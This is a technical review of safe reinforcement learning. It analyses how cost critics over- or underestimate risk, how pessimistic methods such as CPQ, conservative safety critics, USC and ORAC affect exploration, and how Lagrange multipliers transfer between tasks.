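- The critic is accurate for every state and action it has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε.
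- The pretraining data cover the states and actions that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption removes much of the dependence on the later policy. Discounting aside, it ensures that the mask rejects every action that could fail at the next step, so small risks cannot add up. The walkway breaks this assumption because each step there has a 1% or 10% chance of failure, which is below the 20% threshold.

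The coverage assumption is difficult to meet when the target task requires new behaviour. For example, a four-legged robot may never have tried some of the leg movements it needs to reach a higher target speed, so the critic can only extrapolate for those movements. The guarantee also holds only if the target task has the same dynamics as the source task, because the critic is defined using the source dynamics. The list of assumptions omits this condition.

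Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem covers only safety. A critic that is perfectly accurate for an unsafe source policy can meet those conditions and still block actions that the target policy could take safely.

### Whether the critic keeps learning

Updating the critic during fine-tuning would let it adjust to the new policy, but the SQRL paper is inconsistent about whether this happens. The fine-tuning pseudocode takes the critic as an input and updates only the policy and two multipliers, which leaves the critic frozen. Elsewhere, the paper describes a safety layer that adapts alongside the policy, and a corollary of the theorem assumes the critic is recomputed for each new policy. The appendix compares versions with and without online critic training and attributes the online version's higher fine-tuning reward to a less pessimistic critic.

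In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) first train a safety critic on demonstrations of failure, some of which they collected by steering the agent toward the nearest obstacle. They then keep updating the critic under the combination of task and recovery policies that controls the agent. In a simulated task of extracting a block without toppling others, leaving out the pretraining hurt performance much more than leaving out the online updates. The failure data came from the same environment, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a frozen critic would perform after a larger change.

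The newer *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with an untrained cost estimator. It trains simulated robot hands using a fixed guide policy, learned offline, and a new policy that learns online. At each step during the guided part of an episode, both policies propose an action, and the estimator predicts the cost of each, assuming the online policy acts from the next step on. The agent takes the guide's action if its predicted cost fits within what remains of the episode's cost limit and exceeds that of the online policy's action by no more than a set margin. Otherwise it takes the online policy's action, unless neither action fits within the limit, in which case it takes the one with the lower predicted cost. The predictions therefore reflect the policy that will eventually take over, but because the estimator starts untrained, the algorithm needs a warm-up period before it can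 use them.

### Actions missing from the data

Even a critic that assumes the right later policy needs data on the action it is judging. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. An existing filter, which switched to a safety policy when it predicted danger, prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The researchers point out that a safety policy's data may include no examples of the bag being grasped, so a critic trained only on that data has little basis for judging the actions the task requires. Adding data from the task policy, along with a smoother measure of safety and a filter that adjusts actions gradually, raised the rate of safe task completion from 38% to 80%. This result does not show how much of the gain came from the added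 data.

Errors on unfamiliar actions can also make an agent too permissive. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) argues that scores for state-action pairs are meaningful only for actions that the data-collecting policy would take. For a simulated hopping robot, selection by such scores exceeded the cost budget in two of three runs, while selection by scores based only on the state kept the average cost within budget. The paper treats this result as suggestive because the runs varied so much.

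Permissive errors are a particular concern in offline reinforcement learning because the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to correct its estimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that optimisation makes these errors worse. If two actions both cost 10 and the critic's estimates have random errors, the lower estimate will on average be below 10, and a policy optimised for low cost will tend to choose that action. The paper's method trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound on their predictions, although fewer policies then count as safe.

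### How CPQ raises the cost of unfamiliar actions

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) is an offline method that builds pessimism into the critic's training loss. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for datasets that mix safe and unsafe behaviour, where simply imitating the data would reproduce the unsafe part. The loss is

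L(Q_c) = E_D[(Q_c(s, a) − (c + γ E[Q_c(s′, a′)]))²] − ψ E_ν[Q_c(s, a)]

The first term is the usual squared Bellman error on the recorded data D, with a′ drawn from the current policy. The second term, with weight ψ, covers out-of-distribution actions ν at recorded states. It has a minus sign, so predicting higher costs for these actions can reduce the loss.

To find out-of-distribution actions, CPQ samples actions from the policy and passes them through a network trained to encode and reconstruct recorded actions. It treats an action as out-of-distribution if its encoding looks unusual. CPQ does not do the same for states missing from the dataset, so the critic simply extrapolates their values.

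Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows how far one update raises a prediction. If π_β(a|s) is the frequency of an action in the data and ν(a|s) is its frequency among the flagged actions, then

Q_c(s, a) = Bellman target + (ψ/2) · ν(a|s) / π_β(a|s)

With ψ = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, an action that makes up half of the data gains 0.1, while one that makes up 1% gains 5. In practice, CPQ increases ψ until the average prediction for flagged actions reaches 1.5 times the cost limit, so with a limit of 20 the average reaches 30 regardless of the actions' true cost.

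CPQ uses the inflated values only to test whether an action's predicted cost exceeds the limit. Actions above the limit contribute nothing to the policy's objective, whether the prediction is 30 or 300. Xu and colleagues call the critic "distorted" because the high values can spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data. In preliminary experiments, the critic worked poorly in the Lagrangian objective Q − λQ_c. The detector also flagged some familiar actions by mistake, which sometimes left the policy's cost below the limit even without any transfer.

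*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) still uses this kind of deliberate pessimism. It trains its cost critic to keep predicted costs for unsafe and out-of-distribution actions above a chosen threshold.

### Why a fine-tuned agent stays near its old data

Chen and colleagues trained offline with CPQ, then continued online with a standard Lagrangian algorithm. They were therefore using CPQ's critic in an objective where the size of an overestimate matters, the kind that Xu and colleagues had found unsuitable for it.

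Sparse costs add a second error. In many safety datasets, most recorded steps have a cost of zero, and Chen and colleagues found that the pretrained critic predicted extremely low costs for most familiar actions. This error comes more from the data than from CPQ. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with CPQ, the cost was motor torque, which accumulates at nearly every step, so costs were not sparse.

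The two errors can combine. Suppose a familiar action has a reward value of 50 and a true future cost of 6, and an unfamiliar one has a reward value of 90 and a true future cost of 10. Both are within the cost limit of 20. With correct predictions, the unfamiliar action has the higher value of Q − λQ_c for any λ below 10. If the critic overestimates the unfamiliar action's cost as 30, that threshold drops to about 1.7. If the critic also underestimates the familiar action's cost as 0, the threshold drops to about 1.3. At λ = 2, the agent therefore chooses the familiar action and gives up 40 units of reward value, even though both actions satisfy the task's constraint.

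The agent then gathers more data on familiar actions and little on those whose cost estimates are wrong. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in their warm-started agents, which stayed far below the cost limit for a long time without earning more reward. They address it with value pre-alignment, which re-estimates both critics on the offline data before fine-tuning and leaves out the term that inflates the estimated costs of unfamiliar actions.

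## How overestimated costs compound and stall exploration

Because each Bellman target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, an overestimate in one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

### How a small error grows

Suppose every target contains the same upward error b, and let e be the error in the critic's predictions once training has settled. Each prediction then contains the new error plus the discounted error from the next state:

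e = b + γe, so e = b / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.2 in each target adds 20 to every prediction. If the cost limit is 20, an action that leads to no cost appears to use the whole limit. In a safety critic, an error of just 0.001 in each target adds 0.1, which equals a 10% risk threshold. With the discount factor of 0.7 that Srinivasan and colleagues used, the same error would add only about 0.003.

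The error grows gradually. If the critic starts out correct and each round of training replaces all its predictions with the new targets, the error after n rounds is b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). In the first example, this is 0.2 after one round, 12.7 after 100 and 19.9 after 500. After the cause is removed, the error shrinks by only 1% per round, so it takes about 300 rounds to fall from 20 to below 1.

Real errors vary between states and actions. The total error in a prediction is then the discounted sum of the errors that the policy meets after the action:

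e(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ b(sₜ, aₜ)]

If a tenth of the steps on the policy's path have an error of 0.2, the errors add up to about 2. An error at an action the policy never takes doesn't affect the predictions for other actions.

### Penalties, masks and multipliers

The harm from a uniform error depends on how the algorithm uses the critic. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong reward estimate can still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. Cost estimates have less room for error because the algorithm compares them with an absolute limit.

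With a fixed penalty weight λ, overestimating the cost of every action by the same amount doesn't change the agent's behavior. If the critic adds 20 to each cost, every action's score falls by 20λ and the ranking stays the same, so the agent acts exactly as it would with a correct critic.

With a mask threshold of 20, the same error blocks every action with a nonzero true cost. If no action passes, SQRL chooses the one with the lowest predicted risk, and *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same rule.

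The error can also drive up the Lagrange multiplier if the algorithm updates it from the critic. Suppose the error is 25 and the limit is 20. Even a policy with no true cost then has a predicted cost of 25, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the multiplier rises by 0.05 at every update. It never stops rising, because no policy can bring the prediction down to the limit. With an error of exactly 20, it stops rising only if the true cost falls to zero, which many tasks do not allow. When the true cost is near the limit, even a small error can reverse the direction of an update. If a policy's true cost is 19 and the critic predicts 21, the multiplier rises when it should fall.

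Updating the multiplier from measured cost avoids this, but not every algorithm does so. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, update it from the critic's estimates, while the uncertainty-aware method described below uses the average cost observed in training.

With a fixed penalty, overestimating costs is harmless only when the error is the same for every action. Transferred critics tend to overestimate the costs of some actions, especially unfamiliar ones, more than others, which changes how the actions are ranked.

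### Conservative safety critics

Some algorithms overestimate cost on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, wanted to reduce the number of failures during training, when the critic is still unreliable. Their critic predicts the probability of failure, and its loss is

L(Q_c) = ½ E_D[(Q_c(s, a) − target)²] + ω(E_D[Q_c(s, a)] − E_π[Q_c(s, a)])

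The first term is the same squared Bellman error as in CPQ. The second term, with weight ω, lowers the predictions for recorded actions and raises them for actions that the current policy π would choose in the same states. Setting the derivative to zero gives the effect of one full update:

Q_c(s, a) = target + ω(π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

Here π_β(a|s) is the frequency of the action in the data. With ω = 0.01, if the policy chooses an action half the time but the action makes up 5% of the data, its predicted risk rises by 0.09, or nine percentage points. If the two frequencies are swapped, its predicted risk falls by 0.009. The adjustment is zero when the policy matches the data, so the extra caution applies to new behaviour. Averaged over the policy's choices, the adjustment is never negative, and it can compound like the error b because it enters the next round of targets.

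While the agent collects data, the algorithm samples up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one whose predicted risk is below a threshold. If none passes, it takes the least risky. The threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate equals the limit, the threshold is zero, and any critic with positive predictions rejects every action. The algorithm also starts from this setting.

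Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. If the critic overstates the cost advantage by an average of Δ, this bound falls by Δ/(1 − γ). The reduction makes the agent safer but uses up permitted risk. With γ = 0.99, a Δ of 0.0003 uses up the entire 3% limit they used in their experiments.

In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Its rewards were comparable or better, even against an unconstrained agent, though stricter limits slowed the growth of reward. The researchers trained each critic in the task where they used it and kept updating it. Their results therefore show that an agent can learn well with a deliberately pessimistic critic if new data keep correcting it, but not what happens when such a critic moves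 to a new task.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics raise cost estimates over too wide an area, leaving the policy with little information about where the real hazards are. Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), is meant to limit extra caution to actions that are both uncertain and costly.

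USC scores each recorded step by how strongly a small change to it would shift the critic's parameters. A high score means that little other data supports the critic's prediction. The score sets the weight of the conservative term, and the weight doubles if the predicted cost is above average. USC then finds the most uncertain state-action pairs and moves their predictions toward costs interpolated from similar, better-known pairs. A penalty on large changes keeps this adjustment from distorting the critic.

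The published loss does not match its stated purpose. It includes a term that grows with the predicted costs of randomly sampled actions, so minimising the loss as written would lower those predictions, whereas the conservative critic's loss raises the predictions for the policy's actions. The formula may be a misprint, but if the code follows it, the method's gains do not come from selective pessimism.

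Bethell and colleagues measured the shape of the errors by comparing predicted cost maps with the true map in CarGoal2, a simulated task where a car-like robot has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. They computed the mean squared error of the cost gradient, which describes how steeply cost rises toward a hazard. A uniform overestimate would not affect this measure because it leaves the slopes unchanged. The error was 0.58 for a plain safety critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for USC. Yet the conservative critic separated hazardous from safe regions best, with a contrast error of 0.04, against 0.09 for the plain critic and 0.08 for USC. A critic can therefore rank regions well and still misrepresent where the boundary between them lies.

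The next table gives average reward and cost per episode during training, with five runs per method. In the CarButton tasks, the robot must press the correct button. In FetchReach, a robot arm must reach a target. HalfCheetah is a running task with a speed constraint.

| Task (cost limit) | Plain critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | USC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
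| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The conservative critic earned more reward than the plain one in four of the six tasks. In CarButton2 and HalfCheetah, its costs were also higher and exceeded the limit, so some of the extra reward may have come from taking more risk. In CarGoal2 and CarButton1, it earned more reward with lower costs. CarGoal2 is also the task where its gradient error was more than three times that of the plain critic, so a more distorted cost map did not lead to less reward there. The conservative critic did clearly worse only in FetchReach, where results varied widely between runs.

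USC had the highest reward of the three in four tasks, but its average cost also exceeded the limit in four tasks. Its higher rewards therefore do not show how much reward was available within the constraint.

Bethell and colleagues (2025) reported tests of the trained agents in a longer version of the paper. In CarButton2, the most cautious agent was the one with the plain critic, which has no built-in pessimism. It never completed the task in ten runs, earning almost no reward and incurring no cost. The agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 80% of runs and USC in all of them, but both exceeded the cost limit of 5, with average costs of 14.10 and 13.60.

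The longer paper describes the interpolation step as a remedy for over-conservatism, because without it rarely visited regions could stay "permanently over-penalised". In the experiments, the step's clearest effect was on safety. Removing it from USC raised the average cost in CarButton2 from 6.32 to 8.02 and left the reward almost unchanged. In HalfCheetah, removing it raised the cost from 0.20 to 0.62 and the reward from 3.76 to 6.64.

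### Why overestimates persist

New data correct underestimates more readily than overestimates. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, the critic predicts 4 for the first and 16 for the second, and a mask blocks actions with predictions above 15. The agent can take the first action, and the costs it observes will move that estimate toward 10. It never takes the second, so it gets no direct evidence that 16 is too high.

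The usual advice for training with a mask doesn't fix overestimated costs for blocked actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the action the agent executed, not only on the unsafe one the policy proposed. This is sensible because the observed cost belongs to the executed action, but the blocked action gets no new data. A neural network may still lower that action's estimated cost after training on similar ones, depending on how it generalises.

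The fallback rule allows a limited correction. If the critic overestimates costs so much that the mask blocks every action, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, and an updating critic then lowers its estimate for that action. Once the estimate falls below the threshold, the mask allows that action, so the agent no longer needs the fallback and the other actions stay blocked. The agent can then keep repeating the same action even though several better ones are safe. If developers freeze the critic, even this correction does not happen.

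A penalty never rules out an action completely, but a large multiplier can have almost the same effect. Many algorithms use a policy that favours high-scoring actions and keeps some randomness:

π(a|s) ∝ exp((Q(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / T)

The temperature T controls the randomness. If two actions are equally good but the critic overestimates the cost of one by δ, the agent is exp(λδ/T) times less likely to choose it. With λ = 5, δ = 1 and T = 0.5, the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000. An agent that visits the state 1,000 times has about a 4% chance of trying the action even once.

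With λ = 1, the ratio is about 7, so the agent tries the action on roughly one visit in eight and soon collects the evidence to correct the estimate. A multiplier that updates from measured cost can end the stall if it falls far enough. An underestimate has the opposite effect on sampling. With λ = 5, an action whose cost the critic underestimates by 1 is 22,000 times more likely than an equally good one, so the agent tests it almost at once.

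### Early penalties in Island Navigation

An agent can also become over-cautious through its own early failures. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Entering the water ends the episode with a penalty, and only the goal gives a positive reward. Each episode used one of four maps, picked at random, with different start positions, goals and water cells, so that the agent could not memorise a route.

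The agent used a standard deep Q-network, trained to predict the value of each action from an image of the grid. At first the agent explored widely and often fell into the water. Its value estimates then became low in all states, including those far from water. It soon settled into moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode reached its 100-step limit. This kept it out of the water, but it rarely reached the goal.

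A second agent also received its distance to the nearest water cell. It learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for cells three steps away, kept exploring and found an optimal policy. The water was equally dangerous for both agents, but the second could use the distance to easily tell risky states from safe ones, so the early penalties did not lower its estimates everywhere.

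Mani and colleagues attribute the stall to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on what an agent learns. Their experiment shows how a few failures can affect predictions for states where no failure occurred. It did not test cost critics directly, because the network combined reward and penalty in one value, and it did not involve transfer. The researchers then trained a model to predict the number of steps to the next unsafe state, so that an agent does not need to be given this distance.

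Agents with explicit cost constraints can settle into similar behaviour. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks where an agent must reach a target safely and at low cost. It reports that competing methods often kept costs low by staying in safe regions without finishing the task.

### Optimistic exploration

If overestimates persist because the agent never tests them, one remedy is to try actions whose costs are uncertain. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC).

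They first showed the problem in GuardedMaze, another grid world. A short route to the goal passes a spot where a guard is sometimes present. This route costs 20 with the guard and 2 without. A longer route always costs 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5. If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short route costs 4.7 on average but 20 in the worst 5%, so only the long route satisfies the constraint.

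An existing risk-averse algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), often took neither route. It found the long route in 60% of ten training runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time and in 30% when the guard appeared 10% of the time, compared with 100% and 80% for ORAC. A standard Lagrangian agent, which considers only average cost, took the short route every time. The researchers attribute WCSAC's failures to overestimates of the long route's cost. This explanation fits the behaviour, although they do not report the critic's errors directly.

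ORAC trains several cost critics that start from different random parameters. For exploration, it uses an optimistic estimate of cost:

optimistic cost = average prediction − β × disagreement

The disagreement is the standard deviation of the critics' predictions. Suppose the average prediction for an action is 8 and the limit is 5. With β = 2 and a disagreement of 3, the optimistic cost is 2, so the action is worth exploring. If the disagreement is only 0.2, the optimistic cost is 7.6, which is still above the limit. ORAC also uses an optimistic estimate of reward and lowers the weight on cost when the optimistic cost is below the limit. It then shifts the policy's action a limited distance in the direction that looks best under these estimates. The policy still learns from the cautious estimates, so the optimism affects only which data the agent collects.

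The gains were smaller in more complex environments. In a simulation of building energy use, ORAC improved the average reward from −1,418 to −1,299 and raised the average cost slightly, from 623 to 630. Its average cost in the worst 5% of episodes was 703, within the limit of 720. In a robot navigation task, its reward rose from 32.1 to 32.8 at the stricter of two risk settings, a difference well within the variation between runs.

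McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. Li and colleagues later tested a version of it in simulated driving with a cost limit close to zero. On an overtaking task, it caused 3,215 collisions and departures from the road during data collection, compared with 1,665 for their own method, COX-Q. After training, 887 of 2,000 test drives ran out of time with ORAC and none did with COX-Q. The two methods had almost the same number of collisions in these tests, 97 and 99, so ORAC's extra caution brought no clear benefit. Li and colleagues trained each method only once in this environment, so the exact figures could change with another run.

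COX-Q also explores optimistically, but when the predicted cost is over the limit, it looks for a direction that should improve reward without raising cost. It also shortens the step if the average predicted cost would cross the limit. The paper acknowledges that this second rule relies on accurate predictions. If the critic wrongly predicts that a safe action exceeds the limit, COX-Q will not explore in any direction predicted to raise the cost further.

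Disagreement between critics may also be unreliable after transfer. If developers train several critics on the same source data, the critics may all learn the same overestimate, and the optimistic estimate would then stay close to that overestimate. Li and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method, whose critics share training targets and may therefore disagree too little about unfamiliar actions.

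### The case that critics underestimate cost

Several studies have found that cost critics underestimate costs rather than overestimate them. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that underestimation is a key cause of constraint violations during training. As in offline learning, a policy that minimises predicted cost favours actions whose costs the critic has underestimated.

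If three actions each cost 10 and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, the lowest estimate averages 8.5, which is 1.5 too low. This underestimate compounds as an overestimate does. If the error in each target is −0.2 and γ is 0.99, the formula gives a total error of −20.

Gao and colleagues compared the cost critics' predictions in two established algorithms with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low in several environments. Wu and colleagues had already found underestimates in an off-policy algorithm. Li and colleagues also found them early in training on navigation tasks with sparse costs. As training continued, the older methods they tested became either over-conservative or unstable.

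These measurements do not rule out overestimates for actions that the current policy avoids, because the researchers compared predictions only with costs that the policy incurred. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic predicts 7 for five of them and 13 for the others. A policy that minimises predicted cost takes only the actions with a prediction of 7, so the measured bias is −3. The other five predictions are 3 too high, but measuring the policy's own behaviour would not reveal this.

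Gao and colleagues also argue that overestimates spread less than underestimates because the policy avoids actions with high predicted costs. This follows from the discounted sum given earlier, which includes only errors on the policy's path. In ordinary online training, an overestimate therefore rarely both compounds and persists. An overestimate on the path compounds, but the agent also collects data that can correct it, while one off the path can last indefinitely without affecting other predictions.

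A deliberate upward adjustment to the cost estimate is different because training adds it again at every update. A frozen critic is also different because its errors may have compounded in the source task and new data cannot correct them.

Correcting for underestimated costs can make an agent over-conservative. Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound on several critics' predictions, which rules out some safe policies, as in *Don't Trade Off Safety*. To counter this, they add a term that keeps the policy and the multiplier from swinging widely. The agent then collects more data around one good policy, the critics agree more closely, and the agent becomes less over-conservative.

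Gao and colleagues raise costs more selectively. Their method stores states where the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar states. It reduces this addition if the critic's estimates rise too far above observed costs. When the researchers replaced the addition with a fixed constant, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Raising cost estimates everywhere is therefore not a reliable way to make an agent safer.

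### When each bias dominates

A critic is more likely to underestimate cost when the algorithm minimises predicted cost and the critic has no built-in pessimism. The multiplier must be above zero for the algorithm to minimise cost, because otherwise cost plays no part in the policy's objective. Sparse costs make underestimates more likely early in training, when the critic has seen few costly events. Many agents that learn a task from scratch with a soft penalty fit this description, and for them constraint violation is often the more urgent problem.

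Overestimated costs are more likely to dominate behaviour when the agent cannot test the predictions. A mask prevents such tests, and a high multiplier nearly does. The risk is greatest when a frozen critic comes from a source task in which the target task's useful actions were rare or dangerous. Deliberate pessimism adds to the risk by raising the cost estimates for those actions.

Transfer can produce both biases in one critic. The pretrained critic of Chen and colleagues gave estimates that were too low for familiar actions and too high for unfamiliar ones. Raising all the estimates would not correct the difference between the two groups, and lowering them all could make the familiar actions look even safer than they are. Such a critic's average error can be close to zero, so developers need to check the two groups separately. To check actions that the policy avoids, they need to try them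 deliberately, preferably in a simulator where failures do no harm.

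## Lagrange multipliers set for another task

An agent with a perfectly accurate cost critic can still be over-conservative if its Lagrange multiplier was set for another task, because the right multiplier depends on how much more reward the agent can get in the target task by incurring more cost.

### The multiplier as a price

Let R*(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most d. The optimal multiplier is the slope of this curve at the cost limit:

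λ* = dR*/dd

The optimal multiplier λ* is the reward gained per extra unit of permitted cost. If the best policy stays below the limit anyway, raising the limit adds no reward, so λ* is zero.

Suppose a robot can take a normal route at no cost or a shortcut that costs 4, and its average cost per episode must not exceed 2, so it can take the shortcut in at most half of its episodes. In the source task, the shortcut earns 4 more than the normal route. One extra unit of permitted cost would allow the shortcut in another quarter of the episodes, which is worth 1, so the multiplier is 1. In the target task, the shortcut earns only 1 more, so the right multiplier is 0.25. With the old multiplier, the shortcut scores 1 − 1 × 4 = −3 relative to the normal route, so the robot never takes it, even though taking it in half of the episodes would earn an average of 0.5 more per episode and stay within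 the limit.

The opposite transfer is unsafe. If the multiplier is 0.25 and the shortcut has a reward of 4 and a cost of 4 in the target task, its penalized reward is 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 3. The agent always takes the shortcut, and the cost is twice the limit.

New dynamics can have the same effect as new rewards. Suppose the shortcut earns 1 and better tyres reduce its cost to 1.5. The robot can now take it every time without exceeding the limit, so the right multiplier is zero. With the old multiplier of 1, the shortcut still scores −0.5, so the robot avoids it even though the critic correctly predicts the cost of 1.5.

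Even the right multiplier, 0.25, does not make the agent take the original shortcut exactly half the time in this example, because the shortcut and the normal route then have equal scores. An automatically updated multiplier achieves that split by moving above and below 0.25, which makes the agent switch between the routes.

Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. In a task where a simple robot drives to a series of goals, the multiplier chosen for a cost limit of 10 gave a return of 5.80 at a cost of 8.49, and the one chosen for a limit of 25 gave a return of 23.80 at a cost of 25.48. This gives a rough slope of 1.1 extra return per unit of extra cost. In the circle task, agents with an automatically updated multiplier gained only about 0.25 per unit between the same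 two limits, but this estimate is uncertain because returns under the stricter limit varied by about 5 between runs.

The slope can also change with the limit. In the shortcut example, it drops to zero once the limit exceeds 4, because the robot can then take the shortcut every time. If agents may mix policies at random, R*(d) never gets steeper as the limit rises. A multiplier from a stricter version of the same task is therefore either right or too high.

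The optimal multiplier also depends on the units of reward and cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the optimal multiplier ten times larger. When they multiplied the rewards of a navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10, the agents learned very differently. They then rescaled the cost term by the ratio between the sizes of the reward and cost gradients, which measure how strongly each objective changes the policy, and the three learning curves became nearly identical. Rescaling corrects for units, but two tasks in the same units can still need different multipliers.

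### A bound for successor features

Feng, Zhang and colleagues analysed the effect of a wrong multiplier in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*. Their tasks share dynamics but differ in rewards and constraints. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as reaching a goal or picking up an object. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of these features. Multiplying them by the target task's weights gives the old policy's value in the new task without further training.

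The paper keeps a utility above a threshold τ instead of keeping a cost below a limit. Utility could be 1 in each safe state and 0 elsewhere, for example. The Lagrangian value of a policy is therefore

V_r + λ(V_c − τ)

where V_r is its expected reward and V_c its expected utility. In each state, the transferred agent looks at what every source policy would achieve after each action and takes the action with the best combination of reward and utility.

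Let λ̃ be the multiplier the agent uses and λ* the optimal one for the target task. Feng, Zhang and colleagues, in their *Supplementary Material*, prove that the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × [φ_max‖w_r − w_r,i‖ + φ_max‖λ*w_c − λ*_i w_c,i‖ + |λ* − λ̃| + ε(1 + λ̃)] + 2τ|λ* − λ*_i|

for whichever source task i makes this smallest. The weights w_r and w_c define the target's reward and utility, symbols with the subscript i belong to the source task, φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector, and ε is the error in the value estimates. The first two terms and the last one measure how much the tasks differ. The third is the gap between the multiplier in use and the optimal one. With γ = 0.95, a gap of 0.75 adds 30 to the bound.

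The "loss" in this result is the difference between two Lagrangian values, each computed with its own multiplier, and it can hide over-conservatism. In the shortcut example, the best target policy gets a reward of 0.5 and uses the whole cost limit, so its Lagrangian value is 0.5. The over-cautious agent gets no reward but leaves 2 units of cost unused. With its multiplier of 1, its Lagrangian value is 2, which is higher than the best policy's, so its loss is negative.

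This is true in general. The optimal multiplier minimises the highest achievable Lagrangian value, so an agent that acts optimally for any other multiplier achieves at least as high a Lagrangian value under that multiplier. The bound grows with the multiplier gap, but it doesn't limit the reward an over-cautious agent gives up.

### Estimating the multiplier from source policies

Training on the target task would reveal the right multiplier but would defeat the purpose of transfer. Feng and colleagues estimate it from the source policies instead:

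1. Use successor features to estimate each source policy's reward and utility in the target task.
2. Start with λ = 0 and select the source policy with the highest V_r + λ(V_c − τ).
3. Lower λ if that policy's utility is above the threshold and raise it if the utility is below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with shrinking step sizes.

The update in step 3 should be

λ ← max(0, λ − η(V_c − τ))

where η is the step size, because V_c − τ is the derivative of the Lagrangian value with respect to λ. The paper prints V_r in place of V_c, both in the equation and in the algorithm, and the supplement repeats this in its proof. Under the printed rule, a policy with high reward would lower the multiplier however unsafe it was. The error is probably only in the text. In the grid-world experiment described below, the printed rule would usually have kept λ at zero, yet the estimated multipliers led to fewer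 failures than a multiplier fixed at zero.

In the shortcut example, suppose one source policy always takes the shortcut and another never does. At λ = 0, the first scores higher but breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.25, the second scores higher and λ falls. As the steps shrink, the estimate settles at 0.25.

The multiplier λ depends on which source policies are available. The researchers prove that it converges to the best value for random mixtures of those policies, provided that some mixture meets the target's limit. If every source policy breaks that limit, λ keeps rising and the agent becomes too cautious. If they all stay well within it, λ stays at zero, even if a better policy outside the set would need a penalty to stay within the limit.

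Feng and colleagues tested the estimate in a grid world with four rooms, where the agent collects objects and avoids traps. Estimated multipliers led to fewer failures than fixed values of 0 and 1, and updating the estimate less often increased failures. Both fixed values were probably too low, because the cost of entering a trap was only 0.1 while the reward for an object could be as high as 1, so even a multiplier of 1 left many risky objects worth collecting. The experiment suggests that estimating the multiplier improves safety, but it did not test a fixed multiplier that was clearly too high.

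### The mismatch in BallCircle

Chen and colleagues report a much larger gap, a factor of roughly 2,300, in BallCircle, their ball-rolling task. Offline training with the BEAR-lag algorithm ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online fine-tuning with SAC-lag, a standard Lagrangian algorithm, needed about 0.65.

Both algorithms were learning BallCircle, so this gap does not measure a difference between tasks. If they had solved the same problem in the same units, their multipliers should have been similar. Scaling could explain the gap. If BEAR-lag's implementation increased rewards relative to costs, its multiplier would increase by the same factor. But scaling alone would have to account for a factor of 2,300, and Chen and colleagues do not describe any rescaling.

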